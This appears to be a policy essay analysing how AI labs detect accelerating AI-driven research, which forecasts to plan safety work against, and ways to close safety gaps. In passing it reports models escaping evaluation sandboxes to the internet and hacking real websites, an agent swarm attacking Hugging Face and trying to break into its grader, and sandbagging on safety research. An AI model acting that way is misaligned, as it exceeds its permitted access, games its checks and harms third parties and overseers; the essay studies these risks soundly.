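Making researchers twice as productive would not double the overall pace of progress. Suppose AI helps them improve algorithms twice as fast, while computing power still triples each year. Algorithms then become nine times as efficient in a year, and the combined gain is 3 × 9 = 27, which is one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81, or twice the normal pace, without extra computing power, researchers would have to improve algorithms three times as fast.

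Even that may take far more than a threefold rise in productivity, since researchers still have to wait for experiments and tend to use up the easiest ideas first. hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports Anthropic's view that a roughly fourfold rise in productivity would not double progress, because of diminishing returns. This helps explain how Anthropic's staff could tell METR that they were 12 times as productive, while METR estimated only about a twofold speed-up.

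Anthropic revised the test in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision deals with a case in which AI contributes a great deal but the overall pace of progress stays the same. For example, an index of capabilities might normally rise 15 points a year. If other sources of progress weakened, the index might rise only 7.5 points without AI's help but still rise 15 with it. AI would have doubled the pace relative to progress without it, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It reasons that progress will continue at its old rate if the two effects keep cancelling out.

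That is a fair way to define a test for runaway progress, but it allows a steady trend to hide a growing dependence on AI. If the other sources of progress recovered, the pace would jump without AI getting any better at research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The doubling is also meant to come before the worst danger. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes a passage from the company's August report that calls it a potential early warning. Anthropic worries most about automation that feeds on itself until effective compute grows 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold in a single year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, that is about three to ten and a half years of progress in one. The low end is not far above the two years in one that triggers the warning, so if the pace kept rising, the warning might come only shortly before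 the danger.

### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low and judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to fully automate research. It also said it hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability as its current methods saturated. A test saturates when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

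Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had already saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

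Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first chosen something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. The correct result was 15 noes, some after a follow-up, and one missing answer.

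The wording of the options was a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low. The survey also stated that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

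Staff asked whether AI can replace a researcher could also keep correctly answering no even if the pace of progress doubled. METR's point was that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

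METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. The record of public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it works poorly as a warning because it takes months to collect and doesn't exist for a model the company hasn't released.

For earlier warning, METR recommended tracking measures such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on each input to AI research. Researchers can often see an efficiency gain in small experiments before they train a large model that benefits from it. Spending figures would help show whether faster progress came from automation or from a bigger budget. METR also suggested a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%.

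On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections, disclosing the missing answer and describing the improvements to the model's tools as "modest", so the updated version dropped METR's objections on those points. It kept the rest, including the verdict that the evidence was inadequate. METR published both versions in May and advised readers to use the original.

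### The tests Anthropic used in August

Anthropic's next Risk Report reached the same conclusion with less confidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also reports that Anthropic considered the doubling threshold unmet. The company said it was less sure than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios).

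The tests had been losing their value for months. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in the spring, the model beat the best human performance on every automated research task in the set, according to hugobowne. Anthropic again surveyed its staff, this time 18 people, and said it was less confident than for any earlier model that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

The August report introduced a harder test, CoBench, made from problems that Anthropic had met and solved in its own work. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. The score is the share of problems whose root cause the model finds. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff.

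Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Model 2 scored 8 points higher than Mythos Preview, and three more gains of that size would take the score past 85%. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, which suggests that differences of a few points may not mean much.

Anthropic also tracks its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on that index, about a month's progress. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates the model's ability, because Anthropic may not have given a model meant for internal work the usual range of general skills. If he is right, a company that watched only the general index could miss a model that was unusually good at AI research, the skill that matters most for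 this threshold.

METR had also wanted a stronger argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. The August report looked at several of those fields, but some of the evidence was thin. For robotics, Anthropic had one interviewee's estimate of a 10% speed-up.

The August assessment covered the period to July 15, less than four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

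### How long a doubling takes to show

Even with a good index, a change of pace takes time to show. Suppose that an index normally rises 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, and that its pace then doubles to 2.5 points a month. The gap between the index and its old trend grows by 1.25 points a month. If results vary enough that nobody would trust a gap of less than 3 points, the change becomes clear after 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 months. In general:

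months to detect = gap needed / (normal monthly rise × (speed-up − 1))

The table applies this to speed-ups between 1.3 and 3, the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic in October 2026. In each hypothetical case, the company starts a 16-month security project on the day it detects the change, which is about as long as Anthropic gave itself for its general hardening. The last column shows how long AI would have taken to advance as far at its old pace.

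| Speed-up | Months to detect | Months until the project is finished | Progress by then, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 8.0 | 24.0 | 31 |
| 1.5 times | 4.8 | 20.8 | 31 |
| 2 times | 2.4 | 18.4 | 37 |
| 3 times | 1.2 | 17.2 | 52 |

If the pace of AI progress doubled, AI would advance by about three years' worth of normal progress before the project was finished. Detecting the doubling instantly would save only 2.4 of the 18.4 months, because the project's lead time accounts for the rest. The company would save much more time by starting the project earlier, based on a forecast. An alarm is most useful for steps that take days or weeks, such as postponing a training run or limiting what staff may use a new model for.

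Smaller speed-ups are harder to notice. At 1.3 times the normal pace, the change goes unnoticed for eight months. By the time the project is finished, AI has advanced as far as it normally would in 31 months, the same as at 1.5 times the normal pace.

In practice, detection would take longer because an index changes only when someone tests a new model. If the company tests one every two months, the gap after a doubling is 2.5 points at the first test and 5 points at the second, so the alarm comes after four months instead of 2.4.

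### False alarms

A single model that arrived 2.4 months ahead of the trend would also produce a gap of 3 points, even without a lasting change of pace. Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's index, so it would have set off the alarm in this example.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research details are sensitive. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail.

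The jump has at least two other possible explanations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained a larger model with much more computing power, in which case progress could slow again with later models. The company may also have tuned its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to Epoch AI's, which would exaggerate the jump. Naam tried to convert the result to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive figure, although the article points to a possible error in his graph. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reviewed the evidence from the same run of releases and thought Anthropic might be driving an acceleration, but that it was "too early to tell".

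A company can make its alarm more sensitive only by accepting more false alarms. Suppose the random error in each index reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the company takes six readings a year. With a 3-point trigger, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% per reading and 13% over a year. A 1.5-point trigger would halve the detection time to 1.2 months but raise the yearly chance to nearly two thirds. The company could instead wait for two high readings in a row, which would make false alarms rare but add another two months to detection.

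How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much each one disrupts the company's work. A company can accept several a year if it responds with a week of extra tests, but far fewer if it responds by delaying training for six weeks, as Anthropic did with its next model. It could therefore set a low threshold for running more tests and a higher one for stopping training.

### What outsiders can see, and when

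People outside the company usually learn of an acceleration later than its staff do. Anthropic's Risk Reports may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report described the situation as of July 15 and came out on August 14, and the next may not appear until mid-February 2027. A change that began on July 16 could therefore go unreported for seven months. Anthropic added this cut-off to its policy in July 2026 so that its reports could be more thorough, without last-minute additions.

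The policy also provides for a faster warning. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, so the rule cannot make up for slow detection. Outside review takes longer still. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, but METR's review of the February report appeared in May.

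Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but companies may never sell the models most useful for AI research. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warned that public evidence could lag if companies did not quickly release their most powerful systems. Anthropic's staff, for example, use Model 2 heavily, but nobody outside the company can buy access to it.

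*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. It cautions that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, which suggests that better access to evidence would help but might not give enough warning.

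Access within Anthropic has narrowed too. Until July, the company had to share the fully unredacted Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it must share that report with at least 200 employees, and the others receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But fewer employees can now compare the full evidence with the published conclusion and object if the two don't match.

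A company can have the data and still not notice a problem in it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during evaluations, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of past records, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could look for such signs without waiting for the company to find and report them.

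## Which forecast should a company be held to?

An alarm can show that a company's forecast was too slow only after AI progress has started to speed up. Before then, someone has to choose which forecast to judge the company's safety schedule against. The main candidates are the median forecast, the earliest plausible date, the whole range of dates weighted by probability, and the forecast the company itself uses to plan products and buy computing power.

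### Four standards applied to one company

The company in the earlier example has a 20% chance of being ready if automated AI research arrives in early 2027, 70% if it arrives in mid-2029 and 95% if it arrives in 2033. Suppose it can pay for a faster programme that would raise the first figure to 60% and leave the other two unchanged. Suppose also that its orders for computing power make financial sense only if early 2027 and mid-2029 are equally likely. Anna, who gives the three dates 25%, 45% and 30%, would get these results:

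| Standard | Dates that count | Chance of being late now | With the faster programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | Mid-2029 | 30% | 30% |
| Earliest plausible date | Early 2027 | 80% | 40% |
| Probability-weighted | All three | 35% | 25% |
| The company's own forecast | Early 2027 and mid-2029, equally likely | 55% | 35% |

Anna accepts at most a 25% chance of being late. The faster programme just meets the probability-weighted standard, makes no difference under the median standard, and falls short of the other two.

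Forecasting sites and expert panels publish medians, so a company can't easily change one to suit itself. But a company that plans for the median ignores the chance of faster progress. For example, Anna's median would still be mid-2029 if she raised the chance of early 2027 from 25% to 49%.

Planning for the median makes sense if being a month late costs the same as being ready a month early. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), a paper that deals with sales forecasts among other things, gives the general result: the median is the best single forecast if the cost of an error is proportional to its size and the same in both directions, but an earlier or later point is better if errors in one direction cost more. If each month of lateness costs k times as much as each month of being early, the company should aim for the date at which:

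chance that the capability has already arrived = 1 / (1 + k)

That date is the median if k is 1, and the date before which there is a 10% chance of arrival if k is 9. Given Anna's weights, the company should aim for early 2027 if k is more than 3.

Holding a company to the earliest plausible date appeals to people who distrust forecasts because they don't have to agree on exact probabilities, though they still have to agree on what counts as plausible. Maria gives early 2027 a 5% chance, which she could call plausible or not, while Valsorda, the cryptography engineer, would prepare for anything above 1%. This standard also treats an early arrival as certain, so the company would have to buy the faster programme at any price, even if early 2027 had only a 1% chance.

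Weighting every date by its probability avoids both problems if the judge averages the losses rather than the dates. Anna's average date is around the start of 2030. A company that was ready only then would be late in two of her three scenarios, which together have a 70% chance.

The case for using the company's own forecast is fairness. A company that raises money on the expectation that powerful AI will arrive early shouldn't ask the public to judge its safety work as if it will arrive late. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and that it would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Ryan Greenblatt, who quoted the forecast in a post for Redwood Research that November, was sceptical of it and knew of no other AI company with an official forecast. People who share his doubts can still ask Anthropic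 to prepare for the date it gave.

A company may place large orders for computing power even if it sees only a 10% chance that advanced AI will arrive early, because the profits would be enormous if it did. The orders therefore don't prove that the company thinks early arrival is likely. But if it acts on a 10% chance for profit, it would need a good reason not to do the same for safety.

Holding companies to their own forecasts also gives them a reason to forecast later dates or publish no forecast. Capability thresholds created a similar incentive. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says he felt enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. A judge can limit what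 a company gains from forecasting a late date by using the company's date only when it is earlier than the outside forecasts.

The probability-weighted standard is the best of the four for most purposes, because it alone accounts for both how likely an early arrival is and what happens if there isn't one. The company's own forecast is a useful check on the weights.

### When faster safety work is worth its cost

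Meteorologists have long used a rule for deciding when to act on an uncertain forecast. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, traces the rule to work published in 1952 and 1977. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies it to problems such as whether a governor should evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If evacuating costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the hurricane hit, the governor should evacuate when the probability of a hit is above C/L. If C is a tenth of L, the governor should evacuate at an 11% chance, even though the hurricane will probably miss.

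The weather rule assumes that the precaution prevents the loss, whereas faster safety work only makes the loss less likely. Let p be the chance of early arrival, d the cut in the chance of being late if that happens, L the loss if the company is late, and c the cost of the faster work. Speeding up is worth its cost if:

p × d × L > c

The break-even value of p is therefore c / (d × L). It compares the cost of the work with the loss the work may prevent, so unlike the earlier break-even probability, it doesn't require a fixed tolerance for being late. In the example, the faster programme cuts the chance of being late in early 2027 from 80% to 40%, so d is 0.4. Ben puts the chance of early arrival at 60%, Anna at 25% and Maria at 5%.

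| Loss if late | Break-even chance of early arrival | Who should want the faster programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the cost | 50% | Ben |
| 10 times | 25% | Ben (Anna is indifferent) |
| 20 times | 12.5% | Ben and Anna |
| 50 times | 5% | Ben and Anna (Maria is indifferent) |
| 100 times | 2.5% | All three |

Ben's probability of early arrival is 12 times Maria's, but they make the same decision if L is 100c. Two people who both put early arrival at 10% make opposite decisions if one thinks L is 10c and the other thinks it is 100c. The second pair may keep arguing about timelines even though they have the same forecast.

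L is hard to estimate because it combines the damage a disaster would do with the chance that being late leads to one. Suppose the faster programme costs $100 million and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If being late leads to disaster one time in a hundred, L is $10 billion, or 100c. If it does so one time in a thousand, L is $1 billion, or 10c. A better forecast of when automated AI research will arrive would not show which probability is right.

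A company may also use a smaller L than the public would, because it bears only part of the loss. If it counts only a tenth of the damage, its L falls from 100c to 10c and its break-even chance rises from 2.5% to 25%. The company could then accept the public's forecast, calculate correctly and still spend too little on safety.

People who never mention L, the loss from being late, still make an assumption about it. Someone who gives early arrival a 10% chance and rejects the faster programme is assuming that this loss would be less than 25 times the programme's cost.

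### The case for preparing for an early date

The precautionary argument is mainly that being ready too late is worse than being ready too soon. A company that is ready too soon has spent money and staff time it could have used elsewhere, but if it is ready too late, the harm may be impossible to reverse.

A single best guess is a poor basis for decisions when precautions are cheap compared with the loss. Palmer and Richardson compared a single detailed rain forecast for Europe in the summer of 2014 with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability. The single forecast had no value for people whose precautions were very cheap compared with their losses. They would have done better to decide based on how often it usually rains, which could mean always taking the precaution.

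*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives an equivalent rule for reading a forecast's extremes. Someone whose precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss should prepare for rain if the 90% quantile, the amount that rainfall has a 10% chance of exceeding, is above zero. For AI, the comparable planning date is the date by which a capability has a 10% chance of arriving.

Companies are also uncertain about how hard it is to make AI safe. In its Core Views of March 2023, Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely enough. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic wrote that if the situation turned out to be close to the pessimistic scenarios, it might support halting AI progress while safety research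 continued.

One reply to Anthropic is that companies should treat almost every intermediate scenario as nearly pessimistic, because focused work will at best *probably* prevent a catastrophe and even a 1% chance of human extinction is far too high. On this view, nobody should build a new model that has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing such an outcome.

The choice of forecast hardly matters when the limit is this strict. The invented company has a 17.5% chance of being late even under Maria's weights. If 1% of late cases ended in extinction, the risk would be 1,750 in a million, and the faster programme would reduce it only to 1,550.

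The best objection to the strict limit is that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk for a technology with no comparable history. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in July 2025 that people who haven't studied forecasting are bad at estimating chances below 10%. He put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI somewhere between 0 and 10%. Supporters of the limit can answer that a company this uncertain has no grounds for saying its risk is low enough.

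Even a large potential loss doesn't justify unlimited spending, because further work usually achieves less. Suppose a second programme also costs c but would cut the chance of being late by only 5 percentage points. If L is 100c, the second programme is worth funding only if the chance of early arrival is above 20%. Anna would fund it, but Maria would stop after the first programme.

### What early preparation can cost

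Preparing for an early date can delay the benefits of AI. Fist and Khan mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour, and warn against slowing progress lightly. If the faster programme requires the company to hold back a model, c should include the benefits people lose in the meantime. If those losses tripled c while L stayed at 100 times the original c, the break-even chance would rise from 2.5% to 7.5%. Anna would still want the programme, but Maria wouldn't.

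But much early safety work does not delay any model, and Fist and Khan favour preparation that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be small. They also argue that staff and computing power moved out of automated AI research could help spread existing AI more widely, so slowing this research need not slow innovation overall. If the dangers become obvious before anyone has prepared, they fear that politicians will adopt cruder measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. Such measures could delay the benefits of AI for longer than early preparation would.

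Rushed measures can also take people away from slower, better work. Karnofsky says Anthropic's earlier policy led it to concentrate on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a model. He thinks those limits are a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected less glamorous improvements to its general security.

In the example, on Anna's weights, the faster programme lowers the chance of being late by 10 percentage points. But if moving people off long-term research also cut the chance of being ready in mid-2029 by more than 22 points, the overall chance of being late would rise. On Maria's weights, a cut of 6 points would be enough. The case for asking a company to hurry therefore depends partly on what its staff would otherwise be doing.

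But early work can also help later. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's effort to stop jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) gave the company skills it can use against other kinds of misuse. If the faster programme raised readiness in mid-2029 as well as in early 2027, it would be worth more than the rule implies.

A third drawback is lost credibility when early dates pass without incident. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone today to sound an alarm, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist". Forecasters of extreme weather face the same problem. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* proposes valuing forecasts with a penalty for the trust people lose after repeated false alarms.

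The remedy is to state a probability and match the response to it. A company that gives automated AI research a 10% chance of arriving in early 2027, and hires more security staff in response, is not proved wrong if it doesn't arrive then. If the company announces that it *will* arrive then and it doesn't, people will remember the failed forecast. Companies can also lose trust by promising safeguards that they later decide are too burdensome. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who admits that the company and many of its staff once made its commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be, and says this showed poor judgement, including his own.

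The last objection is that nobody can properly test a forecast that gives an early date a low probability. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities over a whole season, but automated AI research will arrive only once. If early 2027 passes without it, someone who had found Ben's 60% and Maria's 5% equally credible should favour Maria by about 70 to 30. But if the forecasts had been 10% and 5%, the odds would remain almost even.

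Slow forecasts have the same weakness. Someone who says a company can safely plan for 2033 is assuming that early arrival is unlikely, and that assumption is just as hard to test. Both sides can make their forecasts easier to test by predicting what should happen along the way, such as how much AI will speed up research by a given month. Several forecasters had to revise their views in November 2026 because they had made predictions of this kind.

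### Goals that are ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's 2026 policy starts from what motivates people inside a company. He argues that public goals produce the most safety work when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals in nearly the same words.

Karnofsky's main example of success is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks that would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply in the company's products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Many of these people had other priorities. He believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without a public goal, though he isn't sure that it was worth the effort.

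The next level of protection, against state-backed attackers, was much harder. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to reach that level of protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or disrupting it about as badly. Staff could attempt long-shot projects that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope that they wouldn't need the full protection soon. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record.

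Progress on one of the new goals has supported his view. Anthropic met its red-teaming goal early, based on its own judgment that its findings were more substantial overall than those of the outsiders it rewards. Its automated system matched or beat the best outside attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one to two days to do work that had taken the outsiders weeks or months.

Even the fastest safety progress a company can achieve may be too slow. Suppose the faster programme is the most the invented company can achieve. On Ben's weights, it lowers the chance of being late from 57.5% to 33.5%. The company has met an ambitious goal, but 33.5% is still above a 25% limit, so its safety progress is inadequate by Ben's forecast.

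Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's goals miss the central danger of automated AI research, but he accepts that aspirations make a company more likely to act. He still calls them "weak precommitment devices", because they do little to bind a company that later changes its mind. He also wants Anthropic to commit firmly to keeping the practical ability to pause. He fears that without such a commitment, it won't be ready to pause even if it wants to.

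Karnofsky doesn't claim that achievable goals are enough. He writes that he never believed such policies could make the risk from AI very low on their own, and he kept the stricter recommendations for the whole industry partly to show what would be needed. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the policy for GovAI, also prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that makes promises it won't keep. Karnofsky's argument is a good one about how to set a team's goals, but it doesn't justify lowering the standard for whether people will be safe. If a company can't meet that standard in time, it should say so rather than call its best effort adequate.

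### Judging with hindsight

Suppose the invented company rejects the faster programme, automated AI research arrives in 2033, and its safety measures are ready. This success is no evidence that the company was right to reject the programme, because it had a 95% chance of being ready by then either way. The company was lucky that progress was slow. If automated AI research had arrived in early 2027, the company would have had a 20% chance of being ready, compared with 60% under the faster programme.

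A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a company was careless. Even if it had bought the faster programme, it would have had a 40% chance of being late in early 2027. And if it bought the programme and the early arrival never came, the purchase may still have been right, just as a governor may be right to evacuate a city even if the hurricane turns away. The company should be judged on whether its decision made sense given the probabilities, costs and possible losses it could have known at the time.

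Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met in November 2026, but its security hardening is not due until July 2027. If nobody steals or tampers with a model in the meantime, that will do little to show that the July date was early enough, though some people will conclude that it was. Even if the risk of a disaster were as high as 1% a month, Anthropic would have about a 93% chance of avoiding one during those months. At 0.1% a month, the chance would be about 99%, so the lack of a disaster would do little to show which risk Anthropic had been running.

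## What can close the gap when safety measures are running late?

A company whose safety measures will come too late can finish them sooner or delay reaching the dangerous capability. Anthropic is trying to do both. It now uses its models to carry out some of its safety research, and in November 2026 it postponed training its next model.

Suppose a security project needs another 18 months and automated AI research is 12 months away, so the project will be six months late. Using AI to speed up the project narrows the gap, but AI also speeds up capability research, which widens it again. Slowing capability research gives the project more time, as long as a rival doesn't automate AI research first.

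### Safety research done by AI

Some of the best evidence that AI can speed up safety work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to correct one known fault in another model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent devised a way to retrain the model, measured the result on tests that the researchers had fixed beforehand, and tried again.

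Anthropic reports that Claude found fixes for all ten faults without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests withheld from the agents, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models more than four times as large as those the agents had practised on.

The study scores a method by how much of the distance to a perfect score it covers:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

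On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while 28 human researchers closed 20%. If a model had started at 60 points out of 100, the agents would have brought it to 94 and the people to 68. The comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because they improved their methods through repeated testing, whereas Anthropic describes the human contribution as "ideas from experienced researchers". If the people had fewer chances to test and revise, some of the difference comes from the number of attempts. Even so, a company that is running late needs attempts that are fast and cheap.

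The fixes also needed little data. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the trained version came close to the released model's alignment scores. Published methods for training open models use hundreds or thousands of times as many examples at this stage. But the comparison with the released model covers only the ten faults, so it doesn't show that the trained version was as well aligned in other respects.

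Anthropic's automated red-teaming provides similar evidence. The system beat outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. Each comparison involved getting a dangerous question past a classifier, a model meant to block the answer. Finding weaknesses in a day or two instead of weeks or months lets a company fix them sooner, but an attacker with a similar system could find them just as fast.

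In both cases, somebody had already defined the problem and knew how to measure success. The August study used its task partly for that reason. But the hardest safety problems may be ones nobody has thought to measure yet. After Anthropic's models hacked real organisations during tests, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe, and it could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An automated researcher can now try to improve a model's score on that exercise, which it could not have done before the incidents.

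### Does automation help capability research more?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether models that help build their successors can speed up alignment research as much as they speed up capabilities research. One reason to doubt this is that a mistake in safety research can make a dangerous model look safe. In capabilities research, researchers can usually see gains in a score, and mistakes usually show up as bad results.

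A post cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment may be harder to automate than capability research because some alignment tasks are "unsafe to verify". For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful model a real chance to seize control to see whether it would. The paper also cites a 2025 Anthropic study of automated researchers that "subtly sandbag", or deliberately do worse work than they could. A model with hidden aims might work honestly on capabilities but sandbag on the research meant to expose it.

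Some safety work also needs people, whatever AI can do. Staff have to install hardware, check suppliers and decide how much evidence is enough. If AI does part of the work k times as fast, then:

time needed = original time × (share left to people + share AI can do / k)

Suppose AI can do half of the 18-month project ten times as fast. The project then takes 18 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 9.9 months. If AI also doubles the pace of capability research, automated AI research arrives in 6 months instead of 12, and the project is still almost four months late. Making AI a hundred times as fast would hardly help, because people would still need nine months for their half. If AI could do three quarters of the work ten times as fast, the project would take just under six months and finish in time.

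There are good replies to this argument. Capability research has bottlenecks too, especially the computing power needed for large experiments, whereas the August study's fixes needed little data. AI is also useful for security, where a flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody points to it. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the work of finding them. That is a lot of work in a short time, but the count doesn't show how many issues remain or how serious the fixed ones were.

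A company can also put a new model to work on safety first and keep it away from capability research for a while, so whether safety or capability research gains more from automation depends partly on management. The August study doesn't show how much of the remaining safety work resembles its ten faults and how much resembles the misalignment that Anthropic's audits missed. If much of it resembles the missed misalignment, a company that is running late will also need more time.

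### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should gain that time by improving their models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

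By pacing, he does not mean a halt. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step would need a waiver from antitrust law so that companies could agree on limits. For China, he suggested four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

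Amodei thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense then because researchers could not have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do all these things, so researchers can observe the faults they need to fix. He believes alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses for the time, including more careful operations, research on models' internal workings and longer testing.

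The argument is persuasive for alignment research but less so for other safety measures. People can develop secure data centres, laws and ways to verify an international agreement without having misbehaving models to study. If companies and governments had begun this work in 2023, some of it would be ready now. In 2028, people may also say the same of today's models, that they were too primitive to teach researchers much about the systems that matter. But the ten faults in the August study suggest that today's models are useful to study, at least for the problems they share with their successors.

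### The speed limit

In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and require matching safety gains before models can pass certain capability thresholds. Risk assessments would be due when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and the outside testers could block internal training as well as releases.

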